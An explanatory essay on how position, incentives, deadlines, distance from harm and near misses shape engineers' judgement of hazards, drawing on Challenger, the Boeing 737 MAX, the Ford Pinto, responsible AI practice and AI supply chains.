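A person's position may also affect how large a hazard looks. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, examined the shuttle's reliability in an appendix to the commission's report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

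The shuttle programme eventually lost 2 vehicles in 135 flights, which suggests that the engineers' estimate of the risk was roughly right and the managers' was much too low. If the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least two vehicles would have been about 39 percent. If it had been 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance would have been about one in a million.

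Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines show that engineers disagreed among themselves. Those at NASA's Marshall center put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 300, while those at the company that built the engines put it at 1 in 10,000. Management's figure was again 1 in 100,000. So being an engineer didn't guarantee a realistic estimate, and the engineers whose employer had built the engines were more optimistic than those at Marshall.

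These numbers record a disagreement between small groups at one agency, and they don't show that promotion makes people optimistic. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government to keep the money coming, or may have believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Optimists may also be more likely to become managers. Whatever the explanation, the person who decides whether to delay a launch may be working from a much lower estimate of the risk than the person who asks for the delay.

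Surveys show a milder version of this gap. In a survey of 15 California hospitals published by Singer and colleagues in 2003, frontline workers gave more answers indicating a safety problem than senior managers did. Hospitals aren't engineering firms, and the survey can't show which group was right. Managers may know about improvements that staff haven't noticed yet, but they also hear about the work mainly from people who have reasons to make it sound better than it is. A company that asks only its managers about its safety climate will therefore probably get an overly favorable picture.

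### Designers who could remove the hazard

In construction, designers can reduce hazards that they may not consider their responsibility. Suppose an architect is designing a flat roof with a low wall around the edge. A 42-inch wall would also serve as a guardrail for everyone who later works on the roof. If the wall is lower, each crew has to put up temporary barriers or wear harnesses, and eventually someone will fail to do so. Safety specialists call this kind of choice "prevention through design".

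Such choices could matter a great deal. Behm (2005) reviewed 224 reports on deaths in American construction and judged that 42 percent were linked to the design. Because he knew how each case had ended, the figure may overstate how many deaths a designer could have foreseen. But even half that figure would be a large share to link to designers, who rarely visit the site.

When Hinze and Wiegand surveyed American design firms in 1992, fewer than a third of designers said that they considered the safety of construction workers in their designs. American law and standard contracts make the contractor responsible for safety on the site. A designer who gets involved may worry about becoming liable if something goes wrong, so ignoring a hazard can be the legally cautious choice.

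Gambatese, Behm and Hinze (2005) studied the obstacles to designing for construction safety and concluded that designers needed a different view of their role, motivation, more knowledge of construction hazards and less exposure to liability. Like the password results, their list includes both assignment and competence. The evidence is weaker, though, because it rests largely on what designers and experts think would help.

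Since the mid-1990s, British construction regulations have required designers to consider the safety of the people who will build and maintain a structure, much as the password experiments told developers to store passwords securely. Comparing British and American accident rates wouldn't show whether the requirement works, because the two industries differ in many other ways. The password experiments suggest that a legal duty will get more designers to try, but that some of their efforts won't make the structure safer, just as some developers used Base64, which doesn't protect passwords. For example, a designer might record the low wall on a risk form without making it higher.

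### Whether a safety team makes everyone else careless

Many organizations assign safety to a dedicated team, and there are strong reasons to do so. Specialists know things that a busy product engineer has no time to learn, such as which hash functions attackers have broken. A team with its own budget and direct access to senior management can also object to a release without needing permission from the person who wants it. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia objected that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding, and recommended an independent technical authority.

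Engineers may stop looking for hazards once that is somebody else's job. When the interviewer asked students in the first password experiment what they would do in a company, several said that a supervisor or security expert would check the code or ask for security. One said, "There is definitely another person that understood these kinds of things." If the expert assumes that developers handle the basics, the passwords stay in plain text.

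But this is only what a few students said about an imaginary company, and some may have been making excuses. People who make the argument often cite research on bystanders instead. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), participants heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. Later experiments have generally found that people help less when others are present, though a meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues (2011) found that the effect is smaller when the emergency is dangerous.

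Conditions in the seizure experiment were very different from those in an engineering office. The participants were strangers who had minutes to act and could not talk to one another, while an engineer can ask the safety team whether anyone is looking into the frozen reading. Unlike a safety team, the other listeners also had no special responsibility. Darley and Latané tried a small variation in which the other listener had medical experience, and it made no important difference. The bystander research therefore measures what happens when equals share responsibility in an emergency, and applying it to safety teams is an inference.

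A direct test would count the hazards that product engineers report before and after their company sets up a safety team, and compare those counts with counts from similar departments that don't have a team yet. If the engineers report fewer hazards, the safety team would have to find enough additional ones to make up the difference.

Until someone runs that test, the password experiments are probably the better guide, because they involve developers doing ordinary work. They suggest that a safety team's effect depends on what it asks of everyone else. Most testers will at least try to reproduce any frozen reading before release if the team tells them to. Without such an instruction, they may assume the team is handling the problem.

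## Incentives, deadlines and money

An engineer may accept that it is her job to explain a frozen pressure reading and still not investigate it, because her bonus depends on shipping the pump by Friday. Production pressure like this can undermine safety in three ways. Safety work takes time away from the work that the company rewards. An engineer who raises a problem can lose a promotion or her colleagues' goodwill. And if the company rewards a good safety number, staff can improve the number without reducing the hazard. These problems need different remedies. A longer schedule helps an engineer who is too busy to investigate but not one who is afraid of her manager, and a bonus for low fault counts may lead both to report fewer faults.

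### Time taken from rewarded work

Some of the clearest evidence that hurry changes behaviour comes from an experiment outside engineering. Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building, and placed a man slumped and coughing in a doorway along the route. Five of the eight students who were told they had time to spare offered help, compared with ten of the 22 who thought they were just on time and one of the ten who thought they were late. The groups were small, but the researchers decided who was in a hurry, so the students' characters can't easily explain the difference. The effect is presumably weaker for an engineer whose deadline is several weeks away, since she has time to think.

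*The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior* (2012), a meta-analysis by the psychologist Sharon Clarke, examines pressure in ordinary jobs. Challenge stressors are demands that people can see as a chance to achieve something, such as a heavy workload or a tight deadline. Hindrance stressors are obstacles, such as red tape or contradictory instructions. As Clarke expected, hindrances went with less compliance, less participation, and more injuries and near misses. Challenges had almost no relationship with compliance or injuries, and went with slightly less participation and slightly more near misses, although she had expected them to improve safety behaviour.

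So busy people seem to keep doing the safety tasks their job requires but drop a little of the voluntary work, such as reproducing a two-second freeze. A deadline could also become a hindrance. If a manager demands a full test programme but sets a release date that leaves no time for it, the tester has to work out which of the two contradictory instructions the manager means.

### Companies under financial pressure

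A company's finances could affect safety by changing what managers spend and how hard they push. Airlines are a good place to study this because accidents that kill someone or badly damage an aircraft are hard to hide. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (roughly, operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin so that the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profit. She also allowed for differences between airlines, such as flight length, and for changes across the whole industry.

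An operating margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher went with an accident rate 7.4 percent lower. For a typical airline in the 1980s, this meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The margin of error on this estimate just includes zero, but the effect was larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This is evidence against the idea that the link exists simply because some airlines have managers who are good at both making money and preventing accidents.

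The link seemed to depend on an airline's size. Among the smaller airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with about 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear link. Accidents were so rare that this difference could be due to chance. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines may find it easier to raise money, so a bad year would affect their safety spending less.

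In a later study, Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Every 10 percent deviation from the target, up or down, went with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. If this is right, it may be because a manager who is about to miss narrowly can close the gap by postponing some maintenance, while one who is certain to miss or to succeed gains much less from doing so. This is hard to reconcile fully with Rose's finding that poorer airlines were less safe, but the two studies measured different things, and an airline can be poor and still be close to a modest target.

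Evidence from other industries also suggests that targets matter. Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' profits, and investors can react badly when a company falls short. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22 percent after it missed a forecast by one penny. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or just beat their forecasts, and so were more likely to have strained to reach them, with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample contained 35,350 yearly injury records from the workplaces of 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

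About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. The injury rate at the companies that met or just beat the forecast was 5 to 15 percent higher after adjustment for other differences. Caskey and Ozel found that the extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. The study is observational, and companies that narrowly meet the forecast may differ from others in unmeasured ways. It also counts injuries to workers, which provide little direct evidence about system safety, unlike the accidents Rose studied.

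The link was weaker in three settings: heavily unionized industries, states where injuries raise workers' compensation costs more, and companies with many government contracts, since governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. In each setting, the company faces consequences for injuries sooner or more visibly. This suggests that financial pressure does the most harm when meeting the target brings a quick reward and the consequences of an accident are remote.

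In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that companies followed by more stock analysts had lower injury rates and invested more in safety. Analysts may improve safety by asking about injuries, even though pressure to meet their forecasts can harm it.

### When a low number earns a reward

Suppose a software company pays a bonus to every team that has no "critical" faults at release. A team can earn the bonus by fixing its critical faults or by relabelling them "major". The relabelled faults are just as dangerous, and managers are less likely to hear about them.

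Official injury counts can be far too low where managers want them low. Pransky and colleagues (1999) surveyed industrial workers whose managers had a goal of no reported injuries. Fewer than 5 percent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30 percent said that one had made them miss work or restricted what they could do. The researchers concluded that the safety incentives indirectly but significantly reduced reporting.

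Punishment may affect injury reporting more than rewards do. Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 1,000 apprentice carpenters in the United States and found that reporting of injuries was 50 percent less common where employers disciplined workers for getting hurt. Otherwise they found little connection between reporting and safety incentive programmes. In 2012 the U.S. Government Accountability Office looked for research on such programmes and found only two studies that had examined reporting. Neither found an effect, although several experts believed that rewarding low injury rates discourages workers from reporting.

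Under-reporting is well established, but the evidence that bonuses cause it is weaker than people often assume. Any effect could well be stronger for engineers than for carpenters, because an engineer often has to judge whether an anomaly counts as a safety problem at all, while a broken arm is hard to reclassify. Rose met this difficulty when she studied incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no serious harm, rather than accidents. Airlines reported only 1 to 5 percent as many incidents on international flights as would be expected on similar domestic ones. She thought this was at least partly because regulators were less likely to notice when an airline failed to report an international incident.

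### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The fullest account of the engineering decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others.

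Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and one of its main selling points was that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training to fly it. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". The sales promise had become an engineering requirement that new safety features could conflict with. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed that could be compared with the measured one. Management rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led to a training requirement.

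The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and positioned differently, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test result, although the law didn't require Boeing to.

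In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". This resembles the relabelled software faults. The contract set a penalty for a training requirement but not for a dangerous aircraft, and changing the description of MCAS was an easy way to make the requirement less likely.

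In March 2016, Teal and the programme's general manager approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail's stabilizer further at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a component failed. Teal later said that when he approved the redesign, he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had called the failure catastrophic.

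On both flights that crashed, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the first flight, until the pilots lost control.

Several Boeing engineers had foreseen parts of this. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, colleagues, especially the test pilots, discounted another engineer's concerns about faulty sensor readings. A third asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot could fight the system and end up badly out of trim.

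The programme's rewards favoured the schedule. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016 to thank him for keeping to the schedule. In 2012, Boeing also cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics to save money.

The best evidence on how risky it was to raise a problem comes from a survey that Boeing carried out in November 2016. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that designs meet the rules, so they represent the regulator while Boeing pays them. More than 520 people in this programme took part. Of those who responded, 39 percent had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, 80 percent of them more than once. Their comments mentioned workload, schedules and confusion over their dual role. Although 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure, 29 percent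 were worried about the consequences of doing so, a worry that training staff to use a reporting channel can't do much to reduce.

The survey doesn't show how much the pressure changed anyone's decisions, and it has no comparison group. The committee also chose which of Boeing's documents to emphasize, and it knew which warnings had turned out to be right. Fear of retribution isn't limited to commercial companies. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 34 percent of the agency's safety staff who responded gave it as one reason employees don't report safety issues.

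Still, the documents show how the commercial constraint affected particular engineering decisions, which statistics on profits and accidents can't show. They also show that a company's long-term interest doesn't protect it. The people working on the MAX had a contract and a countdown clock to remind them of the discount Boeing might owe Southwest. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion, about 50 times the largest possible discount.

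Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020. The act led to a review by an expert panel, which in February 2024 reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. The panel also found that Boeing's reorganization of its certification staff had made retaliation against them harder but still possible, particularly through decisions about salary and the ranking of staff for furloughs.

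In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that an employee had pressed a certification representative to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the representative had found that the aircraft didn't comply with the standards. The allegation concerns one aircraft, but staff had reported the same kind of pressure in 2016.

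### Responsible AI work in industry

AI practitioners describe similar conflicts. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who do responsible AI work at companies. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams lack staff and have to fit their evaluations into product teams' schedules, so some check a model for bias only superficially. Leaders often resist when practitioners propose work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some of the practitioners' colleagues avoid responsible AI and choose projects with more resources. Start-ups struggle more than large companies because they are trying to survive.

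Practitioners named four things that might persuade their teams or leaders to support the work:

- making it easier, for example with tools that fit into the way developers already work;
- showing that it protects long-term profits and the company's reputation;
- demand from customers and users;
- existing or expected regulation.

Customer demand and regulation look the most promising of these. Deng and colleagues describe teams whose work on explaining their models' decisions gained support once managers saw that customers wanted it. Regulation gives legal and compliance departments, which managers already listen to, a reason to care. The injury research supports both ideas with better data, since the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker where government customers could reject a company and where the law made injuries expensive. Arguments from long-term profit seem weaker.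 Practitioners in many of the studies thought these arguments produced superficial compliance, and some companies have adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations.

Rewards can help when a company ties them to the work itself. Practitioners used to document their models mostly out of personal conviction, but at some companies good documentation now counts towards their performance targets, and they have kept doing it even though it is laborious. Some box-ticking will probably follow, just as rewarding low injury counts can lead workers to report fewer of their injuries.

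This literature has serious limits as evidence about incentives. It includes 106 interview studies, averaging 27 participants each, and only two controlled experiments. Interviews can show how a conflict over a launch date unfolds, but not how much more safety work people would do if the incentives changed. People who have neglected an evaluation also have a reason to blame the schedule. The four motivators are practitioners' opinions about what would persuade their leaders, and hardly anyone has tested them. The figure of 120 out of 161 counts papers, and researchers often ask about obstacles, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect responsible AI. Much of the work also concerns fairness and transparency, where the harm is usually less sudden than an explosion or a plane crash.

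### Why engineers under the same pressure still differ

Incentives don't explain everything, because engineers in the same position can judge a risk differently. The engineers who discussed MCAS in June 2016 had the same employer and the same launch date, but they disagreed about whether its behaviour was a safety issue. Those who dismissed the concern may have been influenced by the schedule, but they may also have honestly believed that a trained pilot would cope.

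Responsible AI work shows the same variation. In the pre-2023 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, individual advocates typically started the work, often without any formal process or reward. Other developers at those companies, who also had no reward for it, didn't take it up. Incentives can't predict which engineer will act if the term covers every reason for acting, including the advocates' possible private motives, such as pride or a clear conscience.

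The measured effects of money are also small enough that other causes could matter a lot. An injury rate 5 to 15 percent higher matters across a large economy, but individual workplaces differ by much more than that. In the password experiment, asking the freelancers for secure storage made a difference, while doubling their pay had no measurable effect, although the extra pay didn't depend on security.

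Incentives may affect how a company responds to a warning more than they affect who gives it. Boeing's engineers raised concerns about MCAS relying on a single sensor in 2015 and about faulty readings in 2016, during a programme that rewarded people for keeping to the schedule. MCAS still relied on one sensor when the aircraft entered service in 2017.

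## Distance from the harm and feedback from near misses

People who are closer to a danger don't always take it more seriously. Boeing's test pilots were as close to the dangers of MCAS as anyone at the company. One of them judged a false activation catastrophic, but others later discounted an engineer's concerns.

"Close" can mean at least four things. An engineer may see the people a failure would hurt. She may have lived through an accident. She may get quick feedback on her own work, such as a test result within the hour. Or she may know the technology's weak points because she built it.

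One person rarely has all four, and they can have opposite effects. The designer of a pump controller knows which sensor he trusts least, but he may never visit a chemical plant. The operator has reason to worry because she works a few metres from the pump, beside the people it could kill, but she grows more confident each morning as she watches it start without trouble.

### Contact with the people affected

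The best-known experiments on contact took place at a university call centre that raised donations by phone. Grant and colleagues (2007) arranged for some callers to talk briefly with a student whose scholarship the donations had paid for. Other callers read a letter from him or had no contact with him. A month later, the callers who had met him were spending 142 percent more time on the phone than before and raising 171 percent more money, while the others showed no significant change. In a later experiment, Grant (2008) had some lifeguards read stories about rescues, and they went on to work more hours than lifeguards who had read about how the job could benefit them personally.

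These experiments measured effort, which is only part of taking safety seriously. Nobody objects when a caller tries harder and raises more money, but an engineer who wants to delay a release has to disappoint people, possibly including users she has met. Knowing that a hospital badly needs a new pump might make her keener to ship it. The call centre staff also met someone who had benefited from their work, whereas a safety decision usually concerns someone who might be hurt, and nobody can identify that person before the accident.

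Grant and Hofmann (2011) put signs next to soap and gel dispensers in a hospital. Staff used more soap and gel when the sign was about protecting patients from disease than when it was about protecting themselves. This may not apply to engineers' safety work, because washing hands takes seconds and rarely leads to disagreement with a manager.

Radiologists, like engineers, often make decisions about people they never meet. In *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008) added photographs of 267 patients to their CT scans at a hospital in Jerusalem. All 15 radiologists said they felt more empathy. Three months later, the researchers showed them 30 of the scans again without the photographs, all with incidental findings (abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan). In 80 percent of cases, the radiologists no longer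 reported those findings.

The 80 percent figure is weak evidence, despite the attention it attracted. If the researchers picked scans on which radiologists had already reported something, some findings would have gone unreported on a second reading anyway. A radiologist who notices a minor abnormality half the time will miss about half of the ones he noticed the first time, with or without a photograph.

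AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008) describes a better comparison that Turner also presented. He randomly assigned 96 scans to be read twice, with the photograph shown at the first reading, the second, or neither. Reports averaged 59 words with the photograph and 46 without, and they were longer with it whichever reading came first. Radiologists noted an average of 4.0 incidental findings when they saw the photograph first and 2.7 when there was no photograph.

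The details are hard to check. Turner spoke at a conference of the Radiological Society of North America, whose press release gave the number of re-read scans as 81 instead of 30. Turner hadn't submitted the study to a journal when the Daily Herald wrote about it, and no full paper seems to have followed.

Later research doesn't clearly support the idea that patient photographs make radiologists more careful. In *Impact of patient photos on visual search during radiograph interpretation*, Krupinski, Applegate and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten radiologists checking the position of tubes on chest X-rays. The radiologists spent less time looking at the X-ray when there was a photograph beside it. Turner had reported that photographs led to more recommendations, but in a study of nearly 61,000 reports on head and neck scans, radiologists had 15 percent lower odds of recommending further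 imaging when the patient's record included a photograph, according to Radiology Business' *Does placing a patient's photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?* Nobody knows whether fewer recommendations were good or bad for the patients.

Even if Turner's radiologists did write better reports, empathy may not have been the reason, because a photograph also contains information about the patient. Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs*, describe pictures that showed where a foot ulcer was or that a scan belonged to the wrong patient. In one of their earlier experiments, adding photographs raised the detection of simulated wrong-patient errors from 31 to 77 percent.

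### The Pinto recall files

Dennis Gioia saw the harm much more directly than a radiologist looking at a photograph. He joined Ford in 1972 with an engineering degree, an MBA and a strong dislike of how companies behaved, and by the summer of 1973 he was coordinating its vehicle recalls. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992) he tries to explain why he didn't recommend recalling the Pinto, a small car that could catch fire if another car hit it from behind at fairly low speed.

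Only a few reports of Pinto fires reached Gioia. One came with detailed photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died. It disturbed him, but he filed it without marking it as special. Later he saw a burned Pinto at a Ford depot, and his revulsion was "immediate and profound". Soon afterwards he asked his department to consider a recall, although the file still contained little evidence. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against it.

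The department then learned about crash tests Ford had run before production. The fuel tank had ruptured in a potentially catastrophic way in 8 of the 11 cars tested, and the other three had all been modified to protect the tank. Staff compared the Pinto with rival small cars and decided it was only somewhat worse. They again voted against a recall, and so did Gioia. Ford recalled the car in 1978, once the federal regulator had determined that it was defective. Gioia had left three years earlier.

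Gioia says he was following a script, a mental routine for sorting cases quickly. He was overseeing about 100 active recalls, more than half of them related to safety. He treated a case as a problem only if it had frequent reports or a cause he could trace, and at first the Pinto had neither. Early in the job he had woken at night wondering whether he had left someone at risk. He soon learned to keep such feelings out of his work because he thought they would paralyse him.

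Seeing the burnt car led Gioia to ask for a review soon afterwards, but it didn't change the standard that he and his colleagues then applied. Contact with harm may therefore do more to get a hazard reviewed than to get anyone to accept the cost of removing it. This is one man's memory of events almost two decades earlier, and he isn't sure how to judge them himself. For years he believed he had voted correctly, but he later came to think he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

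### Learning the odds from experience

Waiting for frequent reports works for common faults but not for rare ones. Suppose a pump controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each startup. If a tester starts it 100 times, the chance that she sees no failure is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent.

If 1,000 testers each did the same, about 905 of them would see no failures. The other 95 would see at least one, and most of those would conclude that the pump fails once in 100 startups, which is ten times too often. The average of their estimates would be right, but hardly any single estimate would be. In a meeting of ten testers, typically nine would have seen no failures, and the tenth would sound alarmist to them.

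A careful tester would know that 100 startups without a failure are compatible, by the usual 95 percent standard, with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent, which is 30 times the true rate. She would need about 3,000 startups to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

People don't usually make this calculation when they learn from experience. Hertwig and colleagues (2004) asked participants to choose between gambles. Some read the odds, while others learned them by pressing buttons as many times as they liked and seeing what came up. In one problem, participants could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned from experience.

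The difference had two main causes. The people who sampled typically made only about 15 draws across both options, so many of them never saw the large loss. They also gave more weight to their most recent draws, and a rare event is unlikely to be among those. The stakes were small, though, and a 10 percent risk is far larger than the risks most safety engineers worry about.

Engineers often have a calculated risk as well as their own experience, but the calculation may have little effect on how they behave. When Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) described the odds to people and also showed them the result of each choice, they behaved much like people who had seen only the results. Quick feedback is usually helpful, for example in finding a fault that appears in every fifth test, but when a pump has a fault that appears once in 1,000 startups, most of the feedback engineers get suggests that the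 pump is fine.

### Near misses that pass for successes

A near miss should help, because it gives engineers some information about a rare accident before one happens. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people use this information. Their participants were students and NASA employees and contractors. The NASA group had good reason to take near misses seriously, since the agency had lost two shuttles. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss in which only luck had prevented failure. They rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success, but significantly differently after the failure.

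In a second set of experiments, participants decided how to operate a simulated Mars rover that might damage its wheels. In one of these, everyone received data about the risk of failure, but only some received an extra paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. This would explain how an engineer can state the risk correctly and still act as if it were smaller.

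A good record justifies some reassurance. If a tester initially thinks a pump is equally likely to fail once in 100 startups or once in 1,000, then after 100 startups without incident she should be about 71 percent confident in the lower rate. But a startup in which the pressure reading froze counts as an incident, even if it ended safely. Suppose an explosion requires the reading to freeze, which she expects once in 50 startups, and the pressure to climb while it is frozen, which happens in one freeze out of 20. She would then estimate the risk of an explosion at 1 in 1,000 per startup. If the reading freezes four times in the first 100 startups, twice as often as she expected, the risk is probably higher than she thought, perhaps nearer 1 in 500. She would miss this if she looked only at how each startup ended, because she would count all 100 as successes.

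How people interpret a near miss seems to matter a great deal. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect. Before Challenger, NASA's engineers could have interpreted the damage to the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's boosters, either way. AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, says in *Interpreting near misses* that most people find near misses reassuring and that safety professionals are almost alone in routinely treating them as warnings.

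Visible damage is harder to mistake for success than a near miss. *Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control* compares how operators drove NASA's real Mars rover before and after they discovered damage to its wheels. As their perception of the risk changed, so did how far they drove and how often they let the rover steer itself, among other things.

An organization can also influence what its engineers notice. Peter Madsen helped study near misses at NASA, where people were more likely to recognise one when the importance of the project was clear to them and leaders stressed safety, according to Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014). So a poor safety climate may discourage engineers from reporting the frozen reading, and may also keep them from seeing that it is worth reporting.

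### Living through an accident

An accident is hard to interpret as reassuring, but its lesson can fade. Gallagher (2014) found that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a flood in their community. The number of policies then gradually fell back to its earlier level, though the risk of flooding had presumably not fallen. If engineers are similar, someone who joins a refinery a year after an explosion may have more cautious colleagues than someone who joins ten years later.

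People who are responsible for a failure may also have trouble learning from it. KC, Staats and Gino (2013) followed 71 heart surgeons as they adopted a new technique over ten years and more than 6,500 operations. Surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. One likely explanation is that surgeons can blame their own failures on bad luck or a very sick patient, but are less willing to excuse a colleague's failures that way.

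This suggests that the engineer closest to an accident may learn less from it than a colleague who studies it without having to defend any of the decisions. But surgeons get a clear result for each patient, while an engineer may wait years to find out whether a design was dangerous.

### Builders, users and the certainty trough

Knowing a technology's weak points seems the most promising kind of closeness, because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of American nuclear missiles, which nobody could test in wartime conditions. He proposed that people's certainty about a technology depends on how far they are from the work that produces knowledge about it.

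The people who design and test a guidance system know how much judgement goes into the results, so they have some doubts. Outsiders, such as supporters of a rival weapon, have even more. The people in between, who are committed to the programme and rely on the test results but don't produce them, are the most certain. MacKenzie called this the "certainty trough", because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the testing dips in the middle. A release manager who reads a summary of the pump tests would be at the bottom of the trough.

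Feynman's figures for the shuttle's engines only partly fit this idea. Managers were the most confident, as MacKenzie would predict. But engineers at the company that built the engines were more confident than engineers at NASA's Marshall center, who were further from the manufacturing.

MacKenzie drew his curve as a rough summary of his interviews, and researchers have hardly tested it with measurements. The best-known challenge comes from Lahsen (2005), who spent several years observing and interviewing climate modellers. She found that the people who built the models, who had spent years on them and depended on them professionally, weren't always the best judges of the models' weaknesses. Scientists who worked mainly with observations were sometimes more critical. The models were also so large that each modeller had built only part of one and was a user of the rest, which other people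 had written.

An engineer's doubts probably apply mainly to the part she built. An engineer who programmed a pump's pressure display may distrust the display but assume the relief valve is sound, because she knows the valve only from its specification.

### AI work in separate pieces

AI products often combine components from several organizations, which puts most of their engineers far from the final use. Suppose one company trains a speech recognition model, a second builds it into a transcription service, and a third uses the service to sort emergency calls. Poor recognition of slurred speech is a nuisance in dictation but a serious danger for someone phoning about a stroke. The engineer who trained the model may never learn that it handles emergency calls.

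Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers about the questions in responsible AI guidelines. The engineers often thought that answering these questions was beyond their power or not their responsibility, and some thought it was a job for people earlier or later in the supply chain. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), people take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

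The engineers may have a point. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies in the chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when different companies' components interact. Even a conscientious engineer can't investigate a use that nobody has told her about. But the same arrangement gives less conscientious engineers an excuse. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. Interviews can't show how much of this attitude comes from the division of the work. Many of the students in the password experiments also ignored security, even though they were writing the whole registration system themselves.

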